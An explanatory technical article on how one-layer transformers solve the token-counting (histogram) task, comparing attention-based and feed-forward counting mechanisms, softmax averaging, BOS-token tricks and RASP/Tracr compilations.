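# Token counting and histogram mechanisms in small transformers

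## The counting task and the small networks trained on it

A transformer is a neural network that turns each token in an input sequence into a vector, mixes those vectors across positions, transforms each one on its own, and usually repeats the last two steps many times. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of a word; in a toy experiment it can be a single letter. Token counting means reporting how often a token occurs in the sequence. A transformer can't increment a variable in a loop, as an ordinary program would, so it has to compute the count from weighted sums of vectors. Since 2021 researchers have trained very small transformers to count and then worked out from the weights how they do it. They have found two mechanisms. Which of them a network can use depends mainly on the length of its vectors, the number of different tokens and the width of one layer.

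### The tasks

The *histogram task* asks for a count at every position. The input is a sequence x = (x₁, …, x_L) of L tokens from a vocabulary of T possible tokens. The correct output at position ℓ is the number of positions, ℓ itself included, that hold the same token as position ℓ. For example:

[A, B, D, D, B, B] → [1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3]

A occurs once, B three times and D twice, and the answer at each position is the count of the letter there. The symbol k stands for any one of these counts. C may be in the vocabulary, but it does not occur in this input, so the answer does not include a count for it. The order of the letters does not affect their counts, so shuffling the input shuffles the answers in the same way.

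*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the counting task as an example program for RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror what a transformer layer can do. The task suits reverse-engineering because a solution only needs to check which tokens are the same and count the matches, and because anyone can verify the answers by hand.

Two related tasks require only a single number as output. In *query count*, the network outputs how often the last token occurs in the sequence. In *most frequent element*, it outputs the count of the most common token, not the token itself. On [B, B, B, D, D, A], the query count is 1 and the most-frequent-element answer is 3. Both definitions come from *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024). RASP has a similarly named task, Most-Freq, which outputs the tokens themselves in order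 of decreasing frequency. A correct histogram contains both answers, with the query count as its last entry and the most-frequent-element answer as its largest.

The histogram task also has a version closer to language modelling. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trains a two-layer transformer on it. The model gets sixteen tokens from a vocabulary of twelve, then a separator, and must continue the sequence with the sixteen counts, one at a time. But most of the detailed knowledge about mechanisms comes from a simpler network that outputs all its counts at once.

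### A one-layer network, part by part

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, ICML 2025) studies that network, which has one layer. The paper's main experiments use T = 32 and L = 10.

The first part is an embedding table, which holds one vector of d numbers for each of the T tokens. The vector for token t is its embedding, e_t, and d is the embedding dimension. The numbers in the table are learned in training, along with the network's other parameters. Looking up each token of the input gives a matrix x̄ with L rows, one per position, so the three Bs in the example start out as identical rows e_B. The dot product of two embeddings (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how much they overlap. Embeddings with dot product zero are orthogonal, and at most d nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions. Whether d is at least T therefore matters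 a great deal, because it determines whether all T embeddings can be mutually orthogonal.

Next comes token mixing, the only step at which information crosses from one position to another:

x̄' = x̄ + A(x̄)x̄

Here A(x̄) is an L × L matrix. Row ℓ contains the weight given to each position's vector in the sum at position ℓ. The result, x̄'_ℓ, is the mixed token at that position.

The leading x̄ in the formula is the residual connection, which adds the original vector back to the mixture. The task can depend entirely on this term. Suppose every weight in A equals 1/L. Then the mixture for the example sequence is e_A/6 + e_B/2 + e_D/3 at all six positions, so it cannot be used to tell which token is at a given position. The residual connection adds e_A at the first position and e_D at the third, so the mixed token contains both a summary of the sequence and the identity of the token whose count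 the network must output.

Behrens and colleagues fill in the matrix A in several ways. The simplest is a fixed matrix of L² learned numbers, the same for every input. They call this linear mixing, or *lin*. The alternative is attention, where the weights depend on the tokens. Attention multiplies each embedding by a learned d × d matrix W_Q to get a "query" and by a second one, W_K, to get a "key", and the score between positions ℓ and m is the dot product of the query at ℓ with the key at m, divided by √d. In full, the matrix of scores is x̄ W_Q W_Kᵀ x̄ᵀ/√d. Using these scores directly as weights gives the variant *dot*. (Standard attention has a third learned matrix, the value matrix, applied to the vectors before the sum. Behrens and colleagues set it to the identity, which they argue costs no generality.)

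Language models do one more thing to the scores, which is to pass each row through the softmax function. Softmax replaces a list of scores z₁, …, z_n with

exp(κz_i) / (exp(κz₁) + … + exp(κz_n))

for each i. The results are all positive and sum to one. The number κ sets the sharpness: at κ = 0 every position gets the same weight, and as κ grows the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The network needs no separate setting for κ, since multiplying W_Q by a constant has the same effect. The suffix *+sftm* marks the variants with softmax, and it applies to fixed matrices as well as to attention.

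The last option is to add a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, written $, which has its own embedding and appears exactly once, in front of the input. The example becomes [$, A, B, D, D, B, B], which has length L + 1. The variants with attention and a BOS token are called *bos*.

| Variant | Mixing weights | Weights sum to one? | BOS token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lin | fixed matrix, L² learned numbers | not necessarily | no |
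| lin+sftm | softmax of a fixed matrix | yes | no |
| dot | attention scores, 2d² learned numbers | not necessarily | no |
| dot+sftm | softmax of attention scores | yes | no |
| bos | attention scores, 2d² learned numbers | not necessarily | yes |
| bos+sftm | softmax of attention scores | yes | yes |

After mixing, each position's vector goes separately through a feed-forward layer:

f(x̄') = ReLU(x̄'W₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

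W₁ has p columns, one for each hidden neuron, and p is called the feed-forward width. Each neuron takes the dot product of the mixed token with its column, adds a constant from b₁, and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layer can therefore measure the mixed token along p directions in embedding space. With p = 1, it loses whatever the mixed token contains at right angles to that single direction.

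W₂ and b₂ then turn the p neuron values into one score for each possible count, and the network outputs the count with the highest score (the "argmax"). This makes counting a classification problem with at most L classes. The internal value for a count of three can be inexact, as long as three still gets the highest score.

These networks are tiny. At d = 32, with ten count classes, the embedding table has 1,024 parameters and the two attention matrices together have 2,048. A feed-forward layer with p = 1 adds 53, and one with p = 32 adds 1,386. Behrens and colleagues varied d and p independently over fourteen values from 1 to 128 and trained each combination five times for every kind of mixing.

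Behrens and colleagues generated each training sequence by splitting it into blocks of random size, giving each block its own token and shuffling the result. This makes the counts much closer to evenly spread than drawing each token independently and uniformly. With ten such draws from a vocabulary of 32, about 75% of positions would hold a token that occurs only once, so a network that always answered "1" would be about 75% accurate. Each run had 500 rounds of 10,000 fresh sequences, for a total of five million out of roughly 10¹⁵ possible sequences, so a network with a few thousand parameters cannot succeed by memorizing inputs.

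The network has no causal mask (the rule that a position may only draw on earlier positions) and no positional embeddings (the extra vectors that mark where in the sequence a token stands), both of which language models normally have. Omitting them exposes the network to a problem, even though the task does not depend on order.

### Averages lose totals

Weights that are positive and sum to one produce an average, and averages are bad at counting. Take the example sequence and write it twice:

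[A, B, D, D, B, B, A, B, D, D, B, B]

Every count doubles, so the correct answer at each B goes from 3 to 6. A network with softmax attention, no position information and no BOS token gives exactly the same output for both sequences.

To see the cancellation in numbers, let the score be 1 between equal tokens and 0 between different ones, with κ = 1. For a B in the short sequence, the softmax numerator is e ≈ 2.718 for each of the three Bs and 1 for each of the three other tokens, so the Bs together receive 3e/(3e + 3) ≈ 0.731 of the weight. In the doubled sequence they receive 6e/(6e + 6), which is the same, because there are twice as many Bs and each has half the weight. The total weights on A and D are also unchanged, so the mixture at a B is the same vector in both cases. The residual connection adds the same e_B to it, so the feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time,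 receives the same input and produces the same output for both sequences.

This holds for any scores. If n_t is the number of times token t occurs, its total weight as seen from a token s is n_t·exp(κz_st) divided by the sum of n_u·exp(κz_su) over all tokens u. Doubling every count doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the weight stays the same. Adding layers does not help, because the second layer starts from the same vectors, each present twice as often, and the same argument applies. Increasing d and p does not help either.

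Yehudai and colleagues give this argument for query count, but it is older than the work on counting. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that a transformer without positional encodings gives the same output for any two strings in which every symbol makes up the same fraction of the whole. Such a network can't decide whether a string has an even number of a's, because "ab" has one and "abab" has two, but a's make up half of each string. It can decide whether a string has more a's than b's, because that depends only on the fractions. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, make the same point with "10" and "1100", which get identical representations at every layer. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) contains the corresponding result for networks that pool information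 from a node's neighbours in a graph. Taking the mean preserves the proportions of the elements in a collection, but not how many times each one occurs.

There is some evidence that this problem arises in training as well as in theory. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), the task was to count the cells of each colour in a small grid. The natural solution is to give every cell of the matching colour a weight of one and add the weights, but softmax shrinks the weights as the number of matching cells grows, so the sum is always 1. A standard transformer encoder failed to learn the task. The paper attributes the failure to softmax, which is a hypothesis, though the arithmetic behind it is sound.

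The argument holds only under exact conditions, and each suggests a way around it. One way is to drop the softmax. With orthogonal embeddings of length one and scores of 1 and 0, *dot* adds embeddings where softmax would average them, so it produces 3e_B at a B in the short sequence and 6e_B in the doubled one. Another is to add a BOS token, which appears only once even when the rest of the input is doubled, so its share of the attention falls. If it has the same score as a matching token, its weight as seen from a B drops from about 0.196 to about 0.109. RASP's one-head histogram program relies on such a token. Position information also works, and Yehudai and colleagues note that marking only the last position is enough.

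Each network in Behrens and colleagues' experiments works with a single sequence length L, so no network receives both a sequence and its double, and a fraction of 3/6 can only mean a count of three. The duplication argument therefore does not rule out *dot+sftm* or *lin+sftm* on their version of the task. Softmax still prevents any component shared by all the embeddings from carrying the count, because averaging gives that component a weight of exactly one whatever the input. The count instead changes the weight on the token's own embedding, which in the example is about 0.35 at the A, 0.58 at a D and 0.73 at a B. These weights lie along e_A, e_D and e_B respectively, and a feed-forward layer with one neuron can measure only one of these directions.

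Behrens and colleagues describe two counting strategies that differ in which layer compares the tokens. In *relation-based counting*, the attention layer compares each token with all the others, and its scores separate matches from non-matches. The embeddings are such that the number of matches appears along one direction of the mixed token. This direction is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so a single hidden neuron can measure the count. In *inventory-based counting*, the mixing step only adds up the embeddings of the whole sequence. The feed-forward layer then does the comparison with one neuron for each of the T vocabulary items, and the residual connection determines which neuron's total becomes the answer.

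## Counting by comparing tokens in attention

Relation-based counting is simplest in the *dot* variant, which has no softmax. Two conditions are enough. First, the score between two positions is α when they hold the same token and a different value, β, when they don't. Second, some vector w has the same dot product, say 1, with every token's embedding.

Take a position ℓ whose token occurs k times in a sequence of length L. Attention adds up k embeddings with weight α and L − k embeddings with weight β, and the residual connection adds one more embedding with weight 1. Each of them contributes exactly its weight along w, so

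w · x̄'_ℓ = 1 + αk + β(L − k) = (1 + βL) + (α − β)k

The bracket (1 + βL) is the same at every position and for every input of length L, so only k varies. This makes w a *counting direction*, meaning a direction in embedding space along which the mixed token's component depends only on the count. A single hidden neuron with w as its column of W₁ can measure this component.

The residual connection contributes only the constant 1 here. The network would count equally well without it, because the attention scores at position ℓ already depend on the token at that position.

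Orthogonal embeddings of length one meet both conditions. Suppose W_Q is √d times the identity matrix and W_K is the identity. The factor of √d cancels the division by √d, so each score is the dot product of two embeddings. Then α = 1 and β = 0, and w can be the sum of all T embeddings, since each embedding's dot product with that sum is 1. In the running example [A, B, D, D, B, B], the mixed token at a B is 4e_B, with three copies from attention and one from the residual connection. Its dot product with w is 4, or k + 1, and adding a bias of −1 gives the count.

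### Tagged embeddings

*Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), the first version of Behrens and colleagues' paper, proves that *dot* can solve the histogram task perfectly with one hidden neuron whenever d ≥ T. Its proof uses a more elaborate set of embeddings. Start with T orthogonal vectors of length one, u₁ to u_T, and let s be their sum. The embedding of token t is then

e_t = u_t + s

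Every token has its own vector u_t plus a shared tag s. The tag is a sum of vectors that are already there, so it adds no dimension and d = T is enough.

The dot product of two such embeddings has four terms. The first, u_t · u_r, is 1 if the tokens are equal and 0 if they are not. The two cross terms u_t · s and s · u_r are 1 each, and s · s is T. The score is therefore T + 3 for equal tokens and T + 2 for different ones. Every embedding has the dot product T + 1 with s, so w = s/(T + 1) satisfies the second condition. With α = T + 3 and β = T + 2, the projection comes to

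w · x̄'_ℓ = k + 1 + L(T + 2)

For the running example, T = 4 (with C in the vocabulary) and L = 6. The embeddings are e_A = (2, 1, 1, 1), e_B = (1, 2, 1, 1), e_C = (1, 1, 2, 1) and e_D = (1, 1, 1, 2). The score for a pair of tokens is 7 if they are equal and 6 if they are different.

| Token at the position | Scores for A, B, D, D, B, B | Sum of scores | Projection, with residual | After a bias of −37 |
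|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 37 | 38 | 1 |
| D | 6, 6, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 38 | 39 | 2 |
| B | 6, 7, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 39 | 40 | 3 |

The full mixed token at a B is 6e_A + 22e_B + 12e_D = (46, 62, 40, 52). None of its entries is a count, but its dot product with w = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) is 200/5 = 40.

The proof for this variant doesn't need the tags, since plain orthogonal embeddings are enough. But the tags show that mismatches don't have to score zero. In the example, a mismatch gets 6/7 of the weight of a match, and the count is still exact because the large baseline is the same everywhere and the bias removes it. An attention map from such a network would look almost uniform, even though the counting depends entirely on the small differences in it.

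Because of the baseline, the bias is −(1 + L(T + 2)), which is correct for only one sequence length. If the network above receives a seventh token, every count comes out six too high. This can't matter in the experiments of Behrens and colleagues, who train and test at a fixed L, and training that way doesn't penalize a bias tied to L.

### The version with a BOS token

The construction for *bos* has no such baseline. The ordinary tokens get orthogonal embeddings of length one, without tags, and the embedding of the BOS token $ is the sum of all of them:

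e_$ = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

An ordinary token scores 1 with each copy of itself, 0 with every other ordinary token, and 1 with $, because e_$ contains each embedding once. The mixed token is then (k + 1)e_t + e_$. The neuron uses e_$ as the counting direction and computes the dot product of the mixed token with e_$, which is T + k + 1 because e_t · e_$ = 1 and e_$ · e_$ = T.

The appendix of *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* prints a bias of −T for this neuron, which would give k + 1. A bias of −(T + 1) gives k. In the running example, the mixed token at a B is 4e_B + e_$ = (1, 5, 1, 1). Its entries add up to 8, and adding the corrected bias of −5 gives 3.

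This bias doesn't depend on L, so the same weights give the right value for an input of any length. This length independence doesn't come from the BOS token, since removing the token leaves the plain orthogonal version, which measures k + 1 and is also independent of length. Without softmax, the BOS token contributes only a constant vector.

### From one number to a class label

The network still has to turn the neuron's value, h, into a choice among L classes. With p = 1, W₂ and b₂ each hold L numbers, so the score of each class is a straight line in h, with its slope from W₂ and its offset from b₂. The lines for neighbouring classes have to cross halfway between their counts, so that the line for class c is highest when h is near c.

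For L = 3, the slopes −0.75, −0.5 and −0.25 and the offsets 0, −0.375 and −1 do this:

| h | Class 1: −0.75h | Class 2: −0.5h − 0.375 | Class 3: −0.25h − 1 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.875 | −1.25 | class 1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −1.375 | −1.5 | class 2 |
| 3 | −2.25 | −1.875 | −1.75 | class 3 |

The first two lines cross at h = 1.5 and the last two at h = 2.5. All the scores are negative, but this doesn't affect the result because the argmax depends only on which score is largest.

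The same pattern works for any L. Each slope is 1/(L + 1) higher than the one before, and the offset falls by (c + ½)/(L + 1) from class c to class c + 1. Completing the square shows that, apart from terms that are equal for all classes, the score of class c is −(h − c)²/(2(L + 1)), so the count nearest to h gets the highest score. The neuron's value can therefore be off by less than one half without changing the answer. When h is exactly right, the correct class scores 1/(2(L + 1)) higher than its neighbours, which is 0.125 for L = 3 and about 0.045 for L = 10. Multiplying W₂ and b₂ by a constant greater than 1 widens this gap without moving the crossing points.

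The crossing points can also be anywhere. Without a bias, the neuron in the tagged example would produce 38, 39 and 40, and offsets that put the crossings at 38.5 and 39.5 would give the right classes. For the same reason, the misprinted bias would work in a network whose output lines were shifted by one. The ReLU has no effect either, because every value it receives is positive. In relation-based counting without softmax, the network only computes one dot product after attention and then picks the nearest number.

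Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, use the same kind of nearest-count readout on a model that has an attention layer and no feed-forward layer. They point out that the network must store one output vector for each possible count. With regression, the network instead produces a single number, which can be rounded if necessary, and needs only one readout vector regardless of the length L. At equal precision, the storage needed for the classifier's output layer therefore grows in proportion to L relative to that for regression.

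For regression, Shaffy and colleagues prove that attention without softmax can count exactly, with weights that do not grow with the length of the input. Their task is to count the spaces in a text that ends in a boundary symbol, with all letters treated as one symbol. Three dimensions are enough. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be orthogonal unit vectors. The boundary symbol gets f₁, a space gets f₁ + f₂, a letter gets f₁ + f₃, and the readout vector is f₂. All four are multiplied by d^(1/8), which cancels the division by √d. Spaces and letters get the same attention score from the boundary symbol, but only spaces have a component along f₂, so each space adds exactly 1 to the output and each letter adds 0.

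This method counts in attention without comparing tokens. It works because the designer knows in advance that spaces are the tokens to count and can build that into the readout vector. In the histogram task, the token to count changes from position to position. When only one neuron follows the attention layer, the layer has to handle that change through its scores.

### What trained networks do

According to *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, trained *dot* networks with p = 1 and no BOS token match the construction's performance once d ≥ T.

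That seems to conflict with RASP, the programming language for transformers. Weiss and colleagues report that their histogram program compiles to one attention head if the input has a BOS token and to two heads if it doesn't. (A head is one complete set of attention scores, and a layer can have several.) Their program counts in a different way. Each position selects all copies of its own token plus the BOS token, and over those positions it averages a sequence that is 1 at the BOS token and 0 everywhere else. For a B in the running example, this gives the average of one 1 and three 0s, or 1/4. The program inverts that to get 4 and subtracts 1 for the BOS token.

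Without a BOS token, the first position of the input has to take its place. But that position may hold a copy of the token being counted, as it does for the A in the example, where the selection has a width of 1 and subtracting 1 leaves a count of 0. A second head checks whether the first position is a match and, if it is, adds 1 back.

RASP needs all of this because its aggregation step always averages. *Dot* doesn't average, so it needs only one head. The head counts from RASP programs are upper bounds, so a smaller network might still work. For standard softmax attention, the prediction fits the results of Weiss and colleagues, who tested sequences of up to 100 tokens from an alphabet of 26. Without a BOS token, their one-layer networks averaged 99.9% accuracy with two heads and 91.9% with one.

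How much does success at p = 1 reveal about the algorithm inside the trained *dot* networks? More than accuracy usually does. A feed-forward layer with one neuron receives one number per position, so it has no room for a separate detector for each token. Write v_u for the dot product of token u's embedding with the neuron's column of W₁, z_su for the score that token s gives to token u, and n_u for the number of times u occurs. At a position that holds s, the neuron receives, before its bias,

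v_s + (the sum over all u of n_u · z_su · v_u)

For this number to track the count of s in every sequence, the product z_su · v_u must be about the same for all tokens u other than s, and different when u is s. The size of the difference must also be about the same for every s. This requires comparing tokens, which the network can do only in attention. A fixed mixing matrix couldn't compare them, because a token's contribution would be the same whichever token was at the counting position.

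The argument also explains the condition on d. A T × T table with one value for matches and another for mismatches has rank at least T − 1, so vectors with fewer than T − 1 entries cannot reproduce it exactly. Networks with shorter embeddings therefore compare tokens with some error.

But the argument fixes only the products. A token whose embedding has twice the usual projection can have half the usual score without affecting the neuron. The tag s isn't required either. Even a network that implemented the published construction perfectly could have completely different weights, because rotating the embedding space and all the matrices with it leaves every output unchanged. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* reports that learned weights resemble the constructions without matching them one to one, which is unsurprising given this freedom. It examines the weights of a *bos+sftm*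 network with p = 2 and a *dot* network with p = 32. For *dot* with p = 1, the case for relation-based counting rests on the elimination argument, not on a reading of the weights.

With p = 32 and T = 32, the elimination argument no longer applies, since a detector for every token would fit. The paper leaves open which algorithm a network uses when both d and p are at least T, and there may be more than one. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) finds that networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) learn several different algorithms, and that one network sometimes runs multiple copies of an algorithm in parallel.

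A resemblance between learned weights and a construction is weak evidence in such cases. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that alignment with a proposed algorithm is necessary but does not guarantee that the model implements it. In an extreme example from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true), and exhaustively tested candidate explanations. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, even under a test that changes internal values and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

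Sun and Toneva compare the internal representations of two models across many variants of each, which doesn't require writing down the right algorithm first. They tested this on hand-built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four designs sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting, and all the models reach at least 96% accuracy. Their similarity measure averaged 0.43 among the different sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. So comparing representations can distinguish algorithms even when the models' accuracy is similar, at least when the algorithms were built in by hand.

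An older experiment gives the most direct look at learned comparison. After the standard encoder failed on coloured grids, *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* removed the softmax and layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. The modified network learned the task perfectly on grids of up to 6 × 6 cells and remained perfect on grids of up to 100 × 100.

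On one 3 × 3 grid, its attention weights are about 0.23 from a cell to every cell of the same colour, including itself, and about 0 to all others. Background cells attend to nothing, because their correct answer is always zero. In the notation above, α ≈ 0.23 and β ≈ 0, so the next layer only has to divide by 0.23 to get the count. Because β is about zero, there is no baseline that depends on the length, which fits the success on larger grids.

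Counting was easier in this task than in the histogram task for two reasons. The colours were supplied as ten orthogonal vectors, so the network didn't have to learn its embeddings. The output also had a separate slot for each colour, so the counts didn't have to share one direction. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce the comparison, but it provides little evidence about whether training produces a common counting direction.

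It also shows how much this mechanism depends on the magnitude of the vectors, which encodes the count. With layer normalization restored in the attention part of the network, accuracy was still 99.97% on 6 × 6 grids but fell to 81% on 10 × 10 grids and 46% on 12 × 12 grids.

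## Recovering a count after softmax

Softmax prevents *dot* from using its counting direction w. The weights in each row sum to one, so the mixed token's component along w is 2 regardless of the count, with 1 from attention and 1 from the residual connection.

In the running example [A, B, D, D, B, B], the tagged embeddings give scores of 7 for a match and 6 for a mismatch. With κ = 1, a B gives each B a weight of e/(3e + 3) ≈ 0.244 and each other letter about 0.090. The A gives itself about 0.352 and each other letter about 0.130. The attention layer still gives matches more weight than mismatches, but the neuron that received 38 at the A and 40 at a B now receives 2 at both.

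Behrens and colleagues argue that a counting direction would have to be present in every token, because the task treats all tokens alike. Giving the embeddings unequal projections on the neuron's direction doesn't help either. If v_t is the projection of token t's embedding, then at a position that holds token s, the neuron receives v_s plus a weighted average of the projections in the sequence.

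A one-layer network with softmax attention, one hidden neuron, no BOS token and no position information makes mistakes, however large d is. Let a be the token with the lowest projection and b the token with the highest. In a sequence of only a's, the neuron receives 2v_a, and replacing some of the a's with other tokens can't lower this value. So at an a, the value for a count of 1 is at or above the value for a count of L, and by the same reasoning it is at or below that value at a b. But each output class's score is a linear function of the neuron's value, so the values at which a class has the highest score form a single interval, and the interval for "1" can't be both above and below the interval for "L".

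The training results are consistent with this. Behrens and colleagues found that *dot+sftm* gets close to 100% accuracy only when d and p are both larger than T, which is when a lookup table in the feed-forward layer becomes possible. The trained attention weights are still higher for matches than for mismatches.

### A token that occurs exactly once

The BOS token makes it possible to recover the count after softmax. It occurs exactly once, so its attention weight falls as more positions share the attention with it.

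Suppose that the BOS embedding has a coordinate of 1 where every other embedding has 0. After mixing, an ordinary position holds the attention weight of the BOS token in that coordinate and nothing else. If the BOS token gets the same score as a match, namely 1, and mismatches get 0, this weight is

e^κ / ((k + 1)e^κ + L − k)

Its reciprocal is easier to read: k + 1 + (L − k)e^(−κ). The k matches and the BOS token contribute 1 each, and every mismatch contributes e^(−κ). With sharp matching (large κ), the mismatches vanish and the weight is 1/(k + 1). With κ = 1 it is e/((k + 1)e + L − k). For L = 10, the weights are:

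| Count k | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp matching | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| κ = 1 | 0.188 | 0.168 | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.091 |

Both rows end at 1/11, because a sequence with ten copies of one token has no mismatches. In both rows the weight falls with every additional copy, so at a fixed length the weight determines the count. The drops get smaller as the count grows. With κ = 1, the weight falls by 0.020 from k = 1 to k = 2 but by only 0.006 from k = 9 to k = 10.

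Behrens and colleagues use κ = 1 in their proof that *bos+sftm* can solve the histogram task with d ≥ T and one hidden neuron. They don't give the BOS token a coordinate of its own, but reuse the embeddings and the counting direction e_$ from their construction without softmax. Along e_$, an ordinary embedding measures 1 and the BOS token measures T, so attention contributes 1 plus an extra T − 1 for each unit of BOS weight. The residual connection adds 1 and the bias subtracts 1. Writing γ for the BOS weight, the neuron's value is

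(T − 1)γ + 1

For T = 32 and L = 10, this gives 6.84, 4.95 and 3.82 at counts of 1, 5 and 10. The shared component is still present, but it carries no information because it is the constant 1. The count comes entirely from how much the BOS token exceeds the others.

At κ = 1, the BOS token's weight also depends on L. When a token occurs once among twenty, the BOS weight is 0.111. A network whose class boundaries lie halfway between the weights for consecutive counts at L = 10 will classify this as a count of seven. Sharp matching avoids the problem because mismatches then hardly contribute to the denominator.

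A marker that occurs once lets a network recover counts even if attention doesn't compare tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (Li, Mao and Teng, 2026) sets all attention scores to zero, so each of the m tokens in the context gets a weight of 1/m. The marker's share is then 1/m and a symbol's share is its count divided by m, so dividing the symbol's share by the marker's gives the raw count. The network generates text through a sliding window and writes a new marker after the old one drops out. The paper uses these counts to prove that sliding-window transformers can carry out any computation without positional encodings. The attention layer measures all the symbols together and the feed-forward layer has to pick out the right one, so this is a form of inventory-based counting.

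### RASP's selector_width, line by line

RASP provides the marker trick as an operation called selector_width. A selector in RASP is a table of which positions each position selects, and the width is the number of positions selected. In the histogram task, each position selects all copies of its own token, so the width is the count.

RASP has to recover the count from averages. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives a Python version of the language in which the aggregation step sums over the selected positions and divides by the selection's width, the number of positions selected. The count therefore appears only as a divisor. The program keeps the numerator at 1, so the reciprocal of the average is the count.

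Weiss and colleagues write the operation in eight assignments. This is what they compute for the running example [A, B, D, D, B, B] without a BOS token, numbering the positions from 1:

| Variable | Meaning | At the A | At a D | At a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light0 | 1 at the first position, 0 elsewhere | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | same | same |
| or0 | copies of the token here, plus the first position | 1 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
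| and0 | the first position, but only if it holds the same token | 1 | none | none |
| or0_0_frac | average of light0 over or0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| or0_width | 1 divided by or0_0_frac | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| and0_width | average of light0 over and0, or 0 if and0 is empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bos_res | or0_width − 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| nobos_res | bos_res + and0_width | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The variable and0_width exists only to repair the count at the A, where the first position is itself one of the copies.

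With a BOS token in front, the average of light0 is 1/2 at the A, 1/3 at a D and 1/4 at a B, so bos_res is already 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The program returns bos_res without computing and0, so it doesn't need the second attention head.

Weiss and colleagues' compiler works out how many layers and heads a program needs, but it doesn't produce weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does, and building it exposed a problem with "or". The selector or0 needs a score that is high if a position holds the same token or is the first. The obvious method is to add one score for each condition, but a position that meets both then scores 2, and a sharp softmax gives it nearly all the weight.

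In the sequence [B, A, B] without a BOS token, the first position scores 2 and the last scores 1 at the last B, so the average of light0 is close to 1 instead of 1/2. The program would then return a count of 1 instead of 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that, outside special cases, no single attention matrix gives an exact "or" of two selectors that depend on separately stored variables. Their compiler disallows such combinations.

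For selector_width, the compiler avoids the problem by requiring a BOS token. The compiled attention head gives a score of 1 to each selected position and to the BOS token, and 0 to everything else, then multiplies the scores by 100. A position outside the selection therefore gets about 10⁻⁴³ times the weight of a selected one. The head averages a variable that is 1 at the BOS token and 0 elsewhere, so for a selection of width w it outputs x = 1/(1 + w). The next feed-forward layer recovers the width by computing 1/x − 1 = w.

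This feed-forward layer works like a lookup table. Before building any weights, the compiler lists the values each variable could take, which it can do because the vocabulary and maximum length are finite. The first half of the layer sorts x into buckets placed around those values, and the second half assigns each bucket its output. The method therefore needs more buckets for longer inputs.

A compiled head can count anything that a selector can express. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, the selector picks out, for each number in a list, all the numbers no larger than it. If the list has no duplicates, the selector's width (how many numbers it picks out) is the number's place in the sorted list, and a second attention layer moves the number to that place.

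### Training with and without a BOS token

Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to test whether the compiled sizes were sufficient. The embedding dimension was 256 and the feed-forward width was 512. Each network trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 sequences of 0 to 100 tokens, with tokens drawn uniformly from 26 symbols. The validation and test sets had 1,000 sequences each. For each size, they trained four networks with the Adam optimizer and no dropout, using learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.0001 and decay factors of 0.98 and 0.99.

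| Input | Layers | Heads | Best of four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram with BOS | 1 | 1 | 100% | not given |
| Histogram without BOS | 1 | 2 | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Histogram without BOS | 1 | 1 | not given | 91.9% |

With the BOS token, the trained head's attention pattern also matched the program's prediction. Without it, the two-head network was nearly as accurate, but its attention did not match. The program therefore correctly predicted a sufficient size, but the two-head network seems to have learned another way to count.

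The drop to 91.9% shows that one head without a BOS token was harder to train under this recipe, but it doesn't prove that one head is too few. These networks have far more dimensions and neurons than symbols, so they could also use the method with uniform attention, with the first position as the marker. Weiss and colleagues saw something similar in their sorting task. Although their program for it needs two layers, one-layer networks averaged 99.0%, with fairly even attention. Their explanation is that these networks count every symbol and work out the sorted order from the totals.

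The sampling also makes the test easier than the sequence lengths suggest. In a sequence of 100 tokens drawn uniformly from 26 symbols, the token at a randomly chosen position occurs 4.8 times on average. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that these networks could distinguish a count of 40 from 41, where the BOS weights under sharp matching differ by less than 0.001.

A harder task, the double histogram, tests whether a recovered count is accurate enough for further use. For each token, the network must output how many distinct tokens share its count. The program applies selector_width twice, first to count the copies of each token and then to count the tokens with matching counts. With two layers of two heads each, the networks averaged 99.0%. The average fell to 73.5% with one head per layer and to 40.5% with a single layer. Weiss and colleagues also trained one such network with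 a penalty for deviating from the program's attention patterns. It reached 99.9% and its attention patterns resembled the program's, so a network can learn the program's solution, at least with that penalty.

Behrens and colleagues examined the inner workings of a trained network of the kind in their proof. They chose their most accurate *bos+sftm* network with two hidden neurons, which has T = 32, L = 10 and d = 45 and gets 99.9% of counts right. Two neurons can't hold a separate detector for each of 32 tokens, so the network can't be using a lookup table.

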